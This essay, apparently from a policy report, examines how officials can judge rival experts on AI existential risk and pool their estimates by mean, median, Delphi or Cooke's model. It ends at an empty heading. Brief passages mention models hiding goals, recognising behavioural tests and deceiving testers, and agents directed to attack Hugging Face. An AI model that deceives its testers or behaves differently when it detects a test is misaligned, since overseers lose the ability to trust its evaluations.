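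In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how laypeople can choose between experts when they have no time to become experts themselves. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. He does not claim that this evidence will always show which expert to trust.

In Goldman's main sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it correctly. By that standard, nobody can yet identify the experts on controlling superintelligence, because nobody knows whose beliefs are true. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence thoroughly and knows what other researchers think of it. Yudkowsky and Narayanan can both be experts in the weaker sense, although they can't both be right about the danger.

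Some philosophers think it is hopeless for laypeople to try to work out which experts to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether a layperson who is unsure can dependably reach a better-justified opinion by judging the experts' reliability. That doubt may be right about someone watching a television debate, but an official is better placed because they have staff, can call witnesses and can ask a second question when the first answer is evasive.

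### Arguments

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if outsiders can. "Training may reward a model for hiding its goals" is esoteric. "Someone told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face" is close to exoteric, because an official could check it against the instructions and the logs. LeCun and Amodei disagree about what that incident means partly because they describe the instructions differently, so an official could test both men's arguments by reading the instructions, without understanding neural networks.

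Laypeople can't check most of the important premises about superintelligence, so they have to rely on how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. The listener infers from the expert's performance that the expert knows more, and then that the expert's conclusion is right, and either inference can be wrong.

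How well someone argues is an especially unreliable sign of expertise in the debate over AI. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. People who have argued about AI extinction for 20 years have a reply ready for almost any argument, whereas a good machine-learning professor may be hearing one for the first time. In that case, the professor's hesitation shows only that they have spent less time on the debate. An official can correct for this by sending each side the other's best objections in writing and allowing a few weeks for the answers. The official can then judge each answer by whether it deals with the objection, which a careful reader can often do without specialist training.

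### Agreement

Suppose an official thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert who is right five times out of six says it is true. The odds in its favour are then 5 to 1, or 83%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same answer, the odds rise to 25 to 1, or 96%, but they stay at 5 to 1 if the second expert copied the first.

Goldman proves the general rule. Let X and Y stand for two experts' statements that a claim is true. The strength of their joint evidence is

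P(X and Y | true) ÷ P(X and Y | false) = [P(X | true) ÷ P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) ÷ P(Y | X, false)]

The last bracket shows how much evidence the second expert adds. It equals 1, meaning the second expert adds none, whenever that expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This holds even if the second expert follows only 80% or 40% of the time. In Goldman's example, a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand disciples provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

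Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects this as a general principle and gives a qualified defence of counting how many experts hold each view. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he argues that a forecaster's followers can be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all rely on her, their trust is evidence that she is good.

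People can judge a meteorologist by past forecasts because they see the next day whether each one was right. Nobody has seen a researcher proved right about superintelligence. A young engineer who adopts Geoffrey Hinton's or Yann LeCun's view of the danger may have good reason to think him a brilliant scientist, but can't have seen him succeed at this kind of prediction. The engineer's trust is still some evidence for that view, but much weaker evidence than the trust of a meteorologist's audience.

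In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett offers a practical test while answering a related criticism by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. If you could have predicted the second expert's opinion with certainty from the first expert's, the second opinion adds nothing. If the second expert might have disagreed, it may add something. Barnett imagines a student who copies a classmate's answer but has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. If the classmate is right five times out of six and the student never changes a correct answer, the odds that an answer they agree on is right are 10 to 1, or 91%. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than if the student had copied blindly, but weaker than if the student had worked independently.

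METR's review of Anthropic's risk report resembles this case. The reviewers relied on the company's account of the evidence, but they could reject its conclusion and did reject part of its reasoning. Their agreement that the July models posed a low risk is therefore stronger evidence than a second statement from Anthropic, but weaker than a fresh investigation.

Even experts who have never met may not be independent of each other. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chick's sex by one method and a single person uses another. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When the methods disagree, the millions' answer deserves no more weight than the single person's, because everyone who uses the same method gets the same answer. A similar problem arises when ten AI companies run the same behavioural tests, if models can recognise those tests.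 It also arises when superforecasters all start from how rarely disasters have killed most of humanity, or when safety researchers all start from instrumental convergence.

Having more experts on one side does little to settle a disagreement. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. On the other side, 1,171 laboratory employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* because they fear that automated research could advance faster than humans can control it. When a field is divided, Goldman advises asking how reliable each group's members are and how independently they reached their views, since a small group can outweigh a large one. He would not believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists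 were more numerous.

*Value of independence between experts* (2024) argues that it is useful for experts to think for themselves and for a group to cover a wide range of relevant perspectives. An official would have more reason to believe a conclusion about AI if an economist, a security engineer and an alignment researcher all reached it than if three alignment researchers did.

### Credentials and kinds of expertise

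A degree also reflects agreement, because established researchers award it to people they think have mastered their methods and basic facts. It can't be more reliable than those researchers are. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how models learn, but no university can certify that someone knows how to control a superintelligence, because the examiners don't know how either. Hinton and LeCun disagree about existential risk, and the Turing Award doesn't help to choose between them because they shared it.

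The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) describe three kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. People with contributory expertise know enough to advance a field. People with interactional expertise can discuss the field intelligently with those who advance it, as a good science journalist or sociologist can, but can't do the work themselves. People with referred expertise have contributed to one field and apply that experience in another. For example, the manager of a gravitational-wave project may never have built a detector, but knows from earlier research in another field what solving a hard technical problem involves.

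A scientific controversy usually has a small core of people working directly on the disputed question, perhaps a dozen scientists or half a dozen groups. Collins and Evans argue that other scientists have no more authority on that question than the public. A famous computer scientist who talks about alignment without ever having studied it therefore has at most "referred expertise", which is expertise from another field. The same applies to an alignment researcher who predicts what the US Senate will do.

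People without credentials can also be experts. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. The local sheep farmers knew how their flocks grazed and how water ran off the hills, which was directly relevant to limiting the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. The farmers did not need to learn radiation physics to help, as long as the scientists had enough interactional expertise to learn from them. In the AI dispute, the engineers who cleaned up after the Hugging Face break-in may know things about runaway agents that philosophers and laboratory directors do not.

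The table shows roughly what each group brings to the dispute.

| Group | Knows most about | Has little special knowledge of |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | how models learn and where current methods fail | how governments and companies would respond to danger |
| Safety researchers | how training goes wrong and how models behave under test | politics, and how fast businesses adopt AI |
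| Laboratory staff | unreleased models, and the safeguards companies actually use | how their own company looks from outside |
| Forecasters | how often similar events happen, and how to revise an estimate | technical mechanisms and events without precedent |
| Economists | adoption, investment and what competition does to spending on safety | whether an AI system would have dangerous goals |
| Security specialists | how attackers get in and how defenders contain them | what a superintelligence would try to do |
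| Social scientists | how institutions handle warnings and disasters | what future models will be able to do |

No expert is trained in every row of the table, but a p(doom) draws on nearly all of them. A safety researcher who gives one is multiplying an informed estimate of how dangerous the technology is by amateur estimates of when it will arrive and whether society will stop it. A political scientist is better placed to judge how society will respond, but has only an amateur estimate of the danger.

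Collins and Evans admit that their scheme can sort the people within a field but gives almost no help in deciding which fields are relevant. They exclude astrology mainly because its methods and practitioners have no connection with those of the sciences. The dispute over AI risk is partly about which fields are relevant. Some sceptics regard the theory of superintelligent agents as speculation, and some of those who are alarmed consider forecasting from past frequencies useless for something new. An official who gives either group a seat on a panel has already taken a position in that dispute.

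Officials also cannot simply follow the mainstream on existential risk from AI, because the scientific community has not reached a collective verdict on it. The public could follow the mainstream on cold fusion. Martin Fleischmann, who helped found that field, knew far more about it than the members of the public who dismissed his claims. Collins and Evans argue that they were still right to dismiss them, because they could tell that the scientific community as a whole had rejected cold fusion.

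### Interests on every side

Financial interests are often easier for an outsider to discover than technical mistakes. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This does not show which analyses were wrong, since the companies may have chosen to fund work on their most promising drugs. But a reader with time to check only a few would be wise to start with the ones drug companies sponsored.

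Employees of AI companies often own shares, which gain value when investors believe that AI will be very powerful. A warning that the product could end the world may therefore work as advertising. But it can also frighten customers and lead to regulation, so it's hard to say whether owning shares makes employees more or less likely to give such warnings. This question became more important in September 2026 because Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public.

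Coxon seems to have expected the accusation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* that Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested (become his to keep). Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though how good depends on what they were worth. It is no evidence that he was right, because sincere people are often mistaken. It is also no evidence about the motives of the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed.

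Safety researchers have interests of their own. Their jobs and grants exist because funders think the danger is serious, and someone who concluded it was negligible might have to change careers. Sceptics who run or invest in AI companies would lose money if governments restricted the technology. Academic sceptics compete with safety research for grants and attention, and those who predicted for years that language models would soon stall have reputations to protect. Emil Michael, who dismissed Coxon's warning, works for a military that wants to use AI.

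O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Their own paper urges policymakers to concentrate on AI's present social and technical risks, the kind of problem departments like theirs study. That overlap is a reason to look closely at how they sorted the survey answers, since their 3% figure depends heavily on that choice, but it does not justify dismissing the survey.

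Having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false. Whether people could control a superintelligence depends on the system and on what people do about it, not on who profits from discussing it. If a financial motive were enough to disprove a claim, "AI is dangerous" and "AI is safe" would both be false, because people profit from saying each. Under Goldman's more modest rule, it is reasonable to trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased one when there are no other grounds for choosing between them. The rule rarely applies to the AI dispute, because there are nearly always other grounds and it is hard to find anyone prominent with no stake at all.

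A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a company reports that its model deceived a tester, or a safety researcher says the problem looks easier than it used to. Claims that serve the speaker's interest need support that outsiders can verify.

Biases that a whole field shares are harder to catch. Goldman notes that a research community competing for money may get into the habit of overstating its evidence, especially to outsiders. Asking more members of the community won't reveal the habit, because they all share it. The best check is to ask a competent person from a rival field, though that person will have interests too.

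### Are the people closest to AI the best judges?

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance systems, found that the people most certain about a technology are one step away from those who produce the knowledge behind it. They use the technology or are committed to it without doing the detailed work. The people who produce the knowledge see its weaknesses and have doubts, as do outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise. Collins and Evans describe a similar effect in pure science, where researchers just outside a controversy become certain sooner than those inside because they hear only simplified accounts of it.

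O'Donovan and colleagues use this research to predict that the people closest to AI will be less certain about it than those one step removed. Samuel Marks of Anthropic reports that more senior AI developers are generally more worried, which seems to conflict with that prediction.

The two findings are compatible because a researcher can be worried without being certain. Someone who thinks alignment has an even chance of failing is about as uncertain as possible, and has good reason to worry. Doubts about whether people can control a superintelligence are a reason to expect more harm, whereas doubts about a missile's accuracy are a reason to expect less from the missile. The pattern would count against senior staff only if they claimed to be sure of disaster, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" falls far short of that.

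Senior staff may also not be the people closest to the technology. A director who reads summaries of experiments is arguably one step removed and, if MacKenzie's pattern holds, would be too confident about what the next model will do. Marks was also giving an insider's impression. A survey of laboratory staff that recorded both their seniority and their daily work could test that impression.

*Seductive Simulations?* (Lahsen, 2005), which drew on interviews with climate modellers and time spent among them, found that modellers were sometimes worse than the users of their models at spotting the models' flaws. It also found that producers and users were hard to tell apart. Both points apply to AI companies, whose researchers build models and also use them to write code. Laboratory staff have information that nobody else has, but outsiders may still be better at spotting flaws in the models.

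### Track record

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can't grade experts' answers to questions they can't answer themselves, but he points out that some answers become easy to check with time. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Experts with proven records can then vouch for the people they have trained.

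Non-experts can already check the answers to some questions about AI. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
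| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts may have come closer because they tend to expect fast progress in technologies they know well, rather than because they understand AI better. That tendency would also explain why they did worse than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off.

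Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and neither, taken individually, beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament. Some philosophers doubt that expert opinion deserves special weight. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and Mizrahi has argued elsewhere that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. The tournament results support the warning about bias but not the claim that experts do no better than novices.

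The most important result for existential risk is that the Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. Forecasting benchmark scores and forecasting human extinction may require different abilities, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a connection. Either way, neither camp can use its short-range record to show that it is right about the year 2100.

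The missed forecasts weaken the argument that the risk can be dismissed because powerful AI is many decades away. They weaken the sceptics' case in the 2023 debate much less, because those sceptics already expected AI to surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 and still saw little risk.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the superforecasters will again have badly underestimated the speed of progress.

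### Three witnesses before a legislator

In a hypothetical example, a legislator has to vote on a bill that would require government tests of powerful AI models before release. She calls three witnesses.

The safety lead at a large AI company has a doctorate in machine learning and owns shares in her employer. In 2022 she predicted in print that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. She puts the chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI at 20%.

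A professor who has studied machine learning for 30 years calls the risk negligible. In 2022 he wrote that language models would not master competition mathematics this decade. He advises a start-up that builds its products on freely available models.

The superforecaster has an excellent record of predicting elections, wars and legislation. He has no technical training and no stake in AI. He gave the 2025 Olympiad result a 2% chance, and he puts existential risk from AI at 0.5%.

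For each of the four questions in the dispute, the legislator scores each witness on each of Goldman's five tests, from 0 (no reason to rely on this person) to 2 (a strong reason). On the interests test, a 2 means the witness has no evident stake.

| Question | Witness | Arguments | Agreement | Credentials | Interests | Track record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will anyone build it, and when? | Safety lead | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
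| | Professor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| | Superforecaster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Would it be dangerous? | Safety lead | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| | Professor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| | Superforecaster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Would society stop it in time? | Safety lead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | Professor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| | Superforecaster | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| What should be done? | Safety lead | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
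| | Professor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Superforecaster | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If she added up all the scores, the superforecaster would come first with 17 points, ahead of the safety lead with 15 and the professor with 12. But eight of his points are for having no stake in AI, which suggests that he is probably honest but doesn't show what he knows. Without the interests column, the safety lead comes first with 14 points, and the two men have nine each. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much she cares about conflicts of interest, and she learns more by looking at each question separately.

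The legislator has most reason to listen to the safety lead about when powerful AI will arrive. Because the safety lead owns shares in the company, the legislator checks these claims by asking for test results that people outside the company have reproduced. She also asks for the safety lead's other predictions from 2022, because one correct prediction could be luck.

The safety lead scores only one point higher than the professor on whether such AI would be dangerous, and nobody has a track record on this question. She has a reason to call the product safe because she owns shares in the company, and a reason to call it dangerous because her job depends on the danger. The scores are too rough for a one-point lead to mean anything, so the legislator should treat the question as open. She can ask both witnesses what experimental result would change their minds, and whether anyone has tried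 the experiment.

Of the three experts, the superforecaster is the best judge of how society would respond. He has correctly predicted how legislatures and companies behave under pressure, while the safety lead would partly be assessing her own employer. He scores only 1 for track record because none of his past questions involved an emergency in which the danger could copy itself or hide. The legislator would benefit from also calling a security specialist and a political scientist.

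None of the witnesses scores well on what should be done, because the answer depends partly on values. Collins and Evans distinguish the say people have as experts from the say they have as citizens, and on values the witnesses have a say only as citizens. They can tell the legislator what the bill would probably do, but she has to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety. Two of the witnesses also have interests in the outcome. The professor's start-up would lose if the bill covered freely available models, and the safety lead's company might gain if the tests cost smaller rivals more than they cost it.

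None of the three is a good source for a complete p(doom). She would learn more by asking the safety lead for dates and the superforecaster how likely governments are to act once a danger becomes visible. She could also have the professor and the safety lead answer each other in writing about everything in between.

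## Combining estimates that conflict

After questioning the experts and checking their records, an official will usually still have several incompatible estimates, and a minister or budget office may want just one. Suppose three experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. They all mean the same outcome, and the official has no reason to trust one more than another. Three common rules for pooling these estimates give 18.4%, 5% and 3.6%.

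### Three rules, three answers

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

(0.1% + 5% + 50%) ÷ 3 ≈ 18.4%

The median is the middle value, 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability:

Odds: 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.001; 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.0526; 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1

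∛(0.001 × 0.0526 × 1) ≈ 0.0375

0.0375 ÷ 1.0375 ≈ 3.6%

Which answer is right depends on how the experts' estimates relate to the world and to each other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the average of the two. The average of the three experts' estimates, 18.4%, is likewise right for an official who thinks that one of them understands AI correctly and that each is equally likely to be the one. Nearly all of that figure, 16.7 points, comes from the most alarmed expert's estimate of 50%.

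If the sceptic's estimate fell from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the lowest figure in the 2023 debate, the mean would still be 18.3%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall tenfold, to 0.37%. The geometric mean's sensitivity to low estimates is an advantage if the sceptic has strong evidence but a serious fault if the sceptic is merely overconfident. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said.

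According to Tammet and colleagues, the geometric rule is exact in some special cases. In one, two experts start from even odds and have independent evidence, but each exaggerates by squaring the odds their evidence supports, reporting 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. They also cite forecasting tournaments in which moving the pooled odds further from even improved the scores. One version of that adjustment doubles the pooled log-odds, which would turn 3.6% into 0.14%. The adjustment helps when forecasts are too close to even odds, but nobody knows whether estimates of existential risk from AI are too close to even or too far from it.

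If the experts had independent evidence, reported it accurately and started from the same probability, the official should multiply their odds, then divide by the shared starting odds once for each expert after the first. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. The three estimates combine to 0.005% if the experts started at 50%, 1.9% if they started at 5%, and 34% if they started at 1%. An expert who says 5% has seen evidence of danger if they started at 1%, but evidence of safety if they started at 20%. The AI experts probably did not start from the same probability, so this rule is of little direct use, but it gives the official a good reason to ask each of them what they believed before they studied the question.

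The median needs fewer assumptions. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that, with an odd number of experts, the median is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. It also resists exaggeration, since the alarmed expert could say 95% without changing it. But it depends heavily on which experts are asked. Adding two who agree with the sceptic would move it to 0.1%, and adding two who agree with the alarmed expert would move it to 50%.

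According to the same work, averages can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, experts' estimates of an earthquake's severity have a different average on a linear scale than on a logarithmic one. The 18.4% and the 3.6% differ for the same reason, because the geometric rule averages the logarithms of the odds. The median expert is the same on either scale.

The choice of rule can determine whether a policy passes. The $10 billion safety measure discussed earlier passes under every rule, because its break-even probability of 0.04% is below even the sceptic's estimate. But if the same measure cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability would be 4%, and the measure would pass with the mean or the median but fail with the geometric rule. At $2.5 trillion, the break-even probability would be 10%, and the measure would pass only with the mean.

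For a decision based on expected cost, the mean is the most defensible choice if the official can't tell which expert is right, because averaging the three expected losses gives the same answer as using the average probability. The official should still choose the rule before seeing the estimates, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick the rule that favors the policy they want.

### The Delphi procedure

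Experts may also narrow their differences before anyone pools the numbers. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed the Delphi method for this at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organisers write precise questions and recruit a panel.
2. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
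3. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. Each expert answers again, and may keep or change the first answer.
5. After a planned number of rounds, or when the answers stop moving, the organisers report the results.

The panel members never meet and are anonymous to one another, so a junior researcher can disagree with a Turing Award winner without knowing it. According to *Individuals vs. BARD*, a study of a tool for group reasoning, anonymity limits the influence of powerful or dogmatic people.

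In the AI risk study of late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran three monthly rounds. Between rounds they sent participants histograms of the ratings, everyone's written comments and summaries of those comments. They also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave an answer unchanged.

The evidence for Delphi is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Individuals vs. BARD* cites considerable evidence that groups can make better decisions than individuals, but also well-known problems such as groupthink. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found too little evidence on almost all the detailed choices in elicitation to support the usual recommendations. A modest argument for Delphi is that it catches misunderstandings. The summit attendees who meant different things by "disempowerment" could have discovered this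 by reading each other's reasons after the first round.

Delphi can also produce artificial agreement. Suppose seven members of a panel of ten say 5% and three say 50%. If two of the three leave because they are tired of being outnumbered, the mean falls from 18.5% to 10.6% and the share who agree on 5% rises from 70% to 88%, although nobody has changed their mind. In the AI study, 58 of the 272 participants did not complete all three rounds. People may also move their estimates towards the middle of the group's histogram only because they are embarrassed to be at the edge, which makes their new answers partly copies of other people's.

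Organisers can reduce the pressure by not asking for agreement. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, a Delphi study about public involvement in health research, cites the criticism that the method forces consensus, so its organisers also looked for areas of conflict. On questions about who was vulnerable or responsible, Saeri and colleagues counted answers as consensus only if at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% fell on the median itself. They set no such test for the probabilities of harm, where experts still differed sharply about catastrophic outcomes after three rounds. They describe these as disagreements that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves".

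A variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two private estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it with experts who are told that they need not reach consensus or change their first answers. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence.

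Collecting estimates from experts is slow. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts gave a best guess for each estimate, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. A model of one kind of ransomware attack had ten risk factors, and each expert had to estimate all ten for five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets of numbers. Two rounds of this took weeks or months.

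Before relying on any Delphi result, an official should ask for both the first-round and final answers, including the first-round answers of people who dropped out. The reasons people gave for changing their minds matter more than the number who changed them.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi counts every panel member's estimate equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to estimates from experts who do well on a test. His "classical model" is a form of structured expert judgement, a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' estimates. American and European bodies used it for nuclear safety in the 1990s, and scientists used it throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

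The experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. In one example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 45% chance of being between the low and middle values, a 45% chance of being between the middle and high values, and a 5% chance of being above the high value.

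Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. Let N be the number of test questions, p the probability that belongs to a band, and s the share of true answers that landed in it. The analyst adds up over the four bands

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

The calibration score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. The information score, I, rewards narrow ranges. If r is the share of the whole range of plausible answers that a band covers, then

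I = average over the questions of Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst rescales the weights so they add up to one, then takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

This invented example uses 20 test questions. For a perfect expert, 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers would fall in the four bands. The cut-off for C is 0.05 here, but in real studies the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score.

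| Expert | True answers in each band | C | I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Bolder | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 39% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0 |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 answers fell outside them when about two should have, so that expert gets no weight. If the cautious expert puts existential risk at 0.1%, the bolder one at 5% and the overconfident one at 50%, the weighted average is 2%. If they instead say 5%, 50% and 0.1% respectively, it is about 23%. Equal weights would give 18.4% in both cases.

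### Do the weights improve the answer?

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, so there are errors for performance weighting to correct. In early comparisons, it scored better than equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes those comparisons for testing the weights on the same questions, and with the same scoring formula, that had been used to set them.

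A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights with 80% of the questions and found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 2 in 10 million.

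Performance weighting won on a score that multiplies calibration by information, but it improved only information. On the new questions, performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equally weighted ones, but their ranges were much narrower. An engineer who needs a usable estimate can sensibly accept worse calibration to get a narrower range. An official worried about a rare disaster might prefer the wider range, because the disaster is likely to be at its edge.

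Other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, left out one test question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out single questions is biased against performance weights. Dropping a question that an expert answered badly raises the expert's weight, and the analyst then uses that higher weight to predict the answer to the same question.

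Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that giving experts unequal weights is unlikely to bring significant benefits, because real expertise is so hard to measure. They consider ten test questions too few, and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements (quoted in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, 2020). Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, answered that they had ignored extensive public data on experts' performance. He has a point, since he and his colleagues later shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts. But most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke, who invented the method, and his collaborators.

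A newer criticism, more troubling for AI, is that the calibration formula treats the test questions as independent, although they often share a cause. An expert who misjudges one general trend may miss many answers at once and look incompetent. In simulations by Calleo, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

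Officials can get much of the benefit of performance weighting without testing experts, by combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' best guesses gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as the equally weighted combination did. For the salmonella question, the average best guess of 48 experts was 533, and the true number was 200. Combining their full ranges, with or without performance weights, gave a middle value close to 200.

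### What could test an expert on AI catastrophe?

Good test questions resemble the real question and have answers that the experts don't know. To test experts on the arrival of powerful AI, an analyst could ask how unreleased models will score on new benchmarks. For questions about the danger, the analyst could use unpublished safety results from AI companies, such as how often a model deceived its testers. For society's response, the analyst could ask how many days passed between a little-known industrial accident and the first new rule.

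Shared causes would be a serious problem for benchmark questions. The superforecasters' four underestimates of AI results in the 2022 tournament may all have come from one mistake about the pace of progress. Calleo calculates that if the correlation between questions never drops below 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

There is also little sign that skill would transfer, since short-range accuracy in that tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk. If that holds generally, weighting people by their accuracy would mainly make the pooled estimate depend on fewer people, without consistently raising or lowering it. Even in the classical model's usual fields, researchers have mostly shown that skill carries over from some test questions to others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the quantities a study aims to estimate are rarely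 observed.

Waiting for better evidence takes decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts in 2022 and 2023 that had been collected in 1988 and 1997. Performance weights are worth trying for narrower questions that will have answers within a few years, such as the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. For the total risk of existential catastrophe, they would make the result look more reliable than the test questions can justify.

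### When not to average

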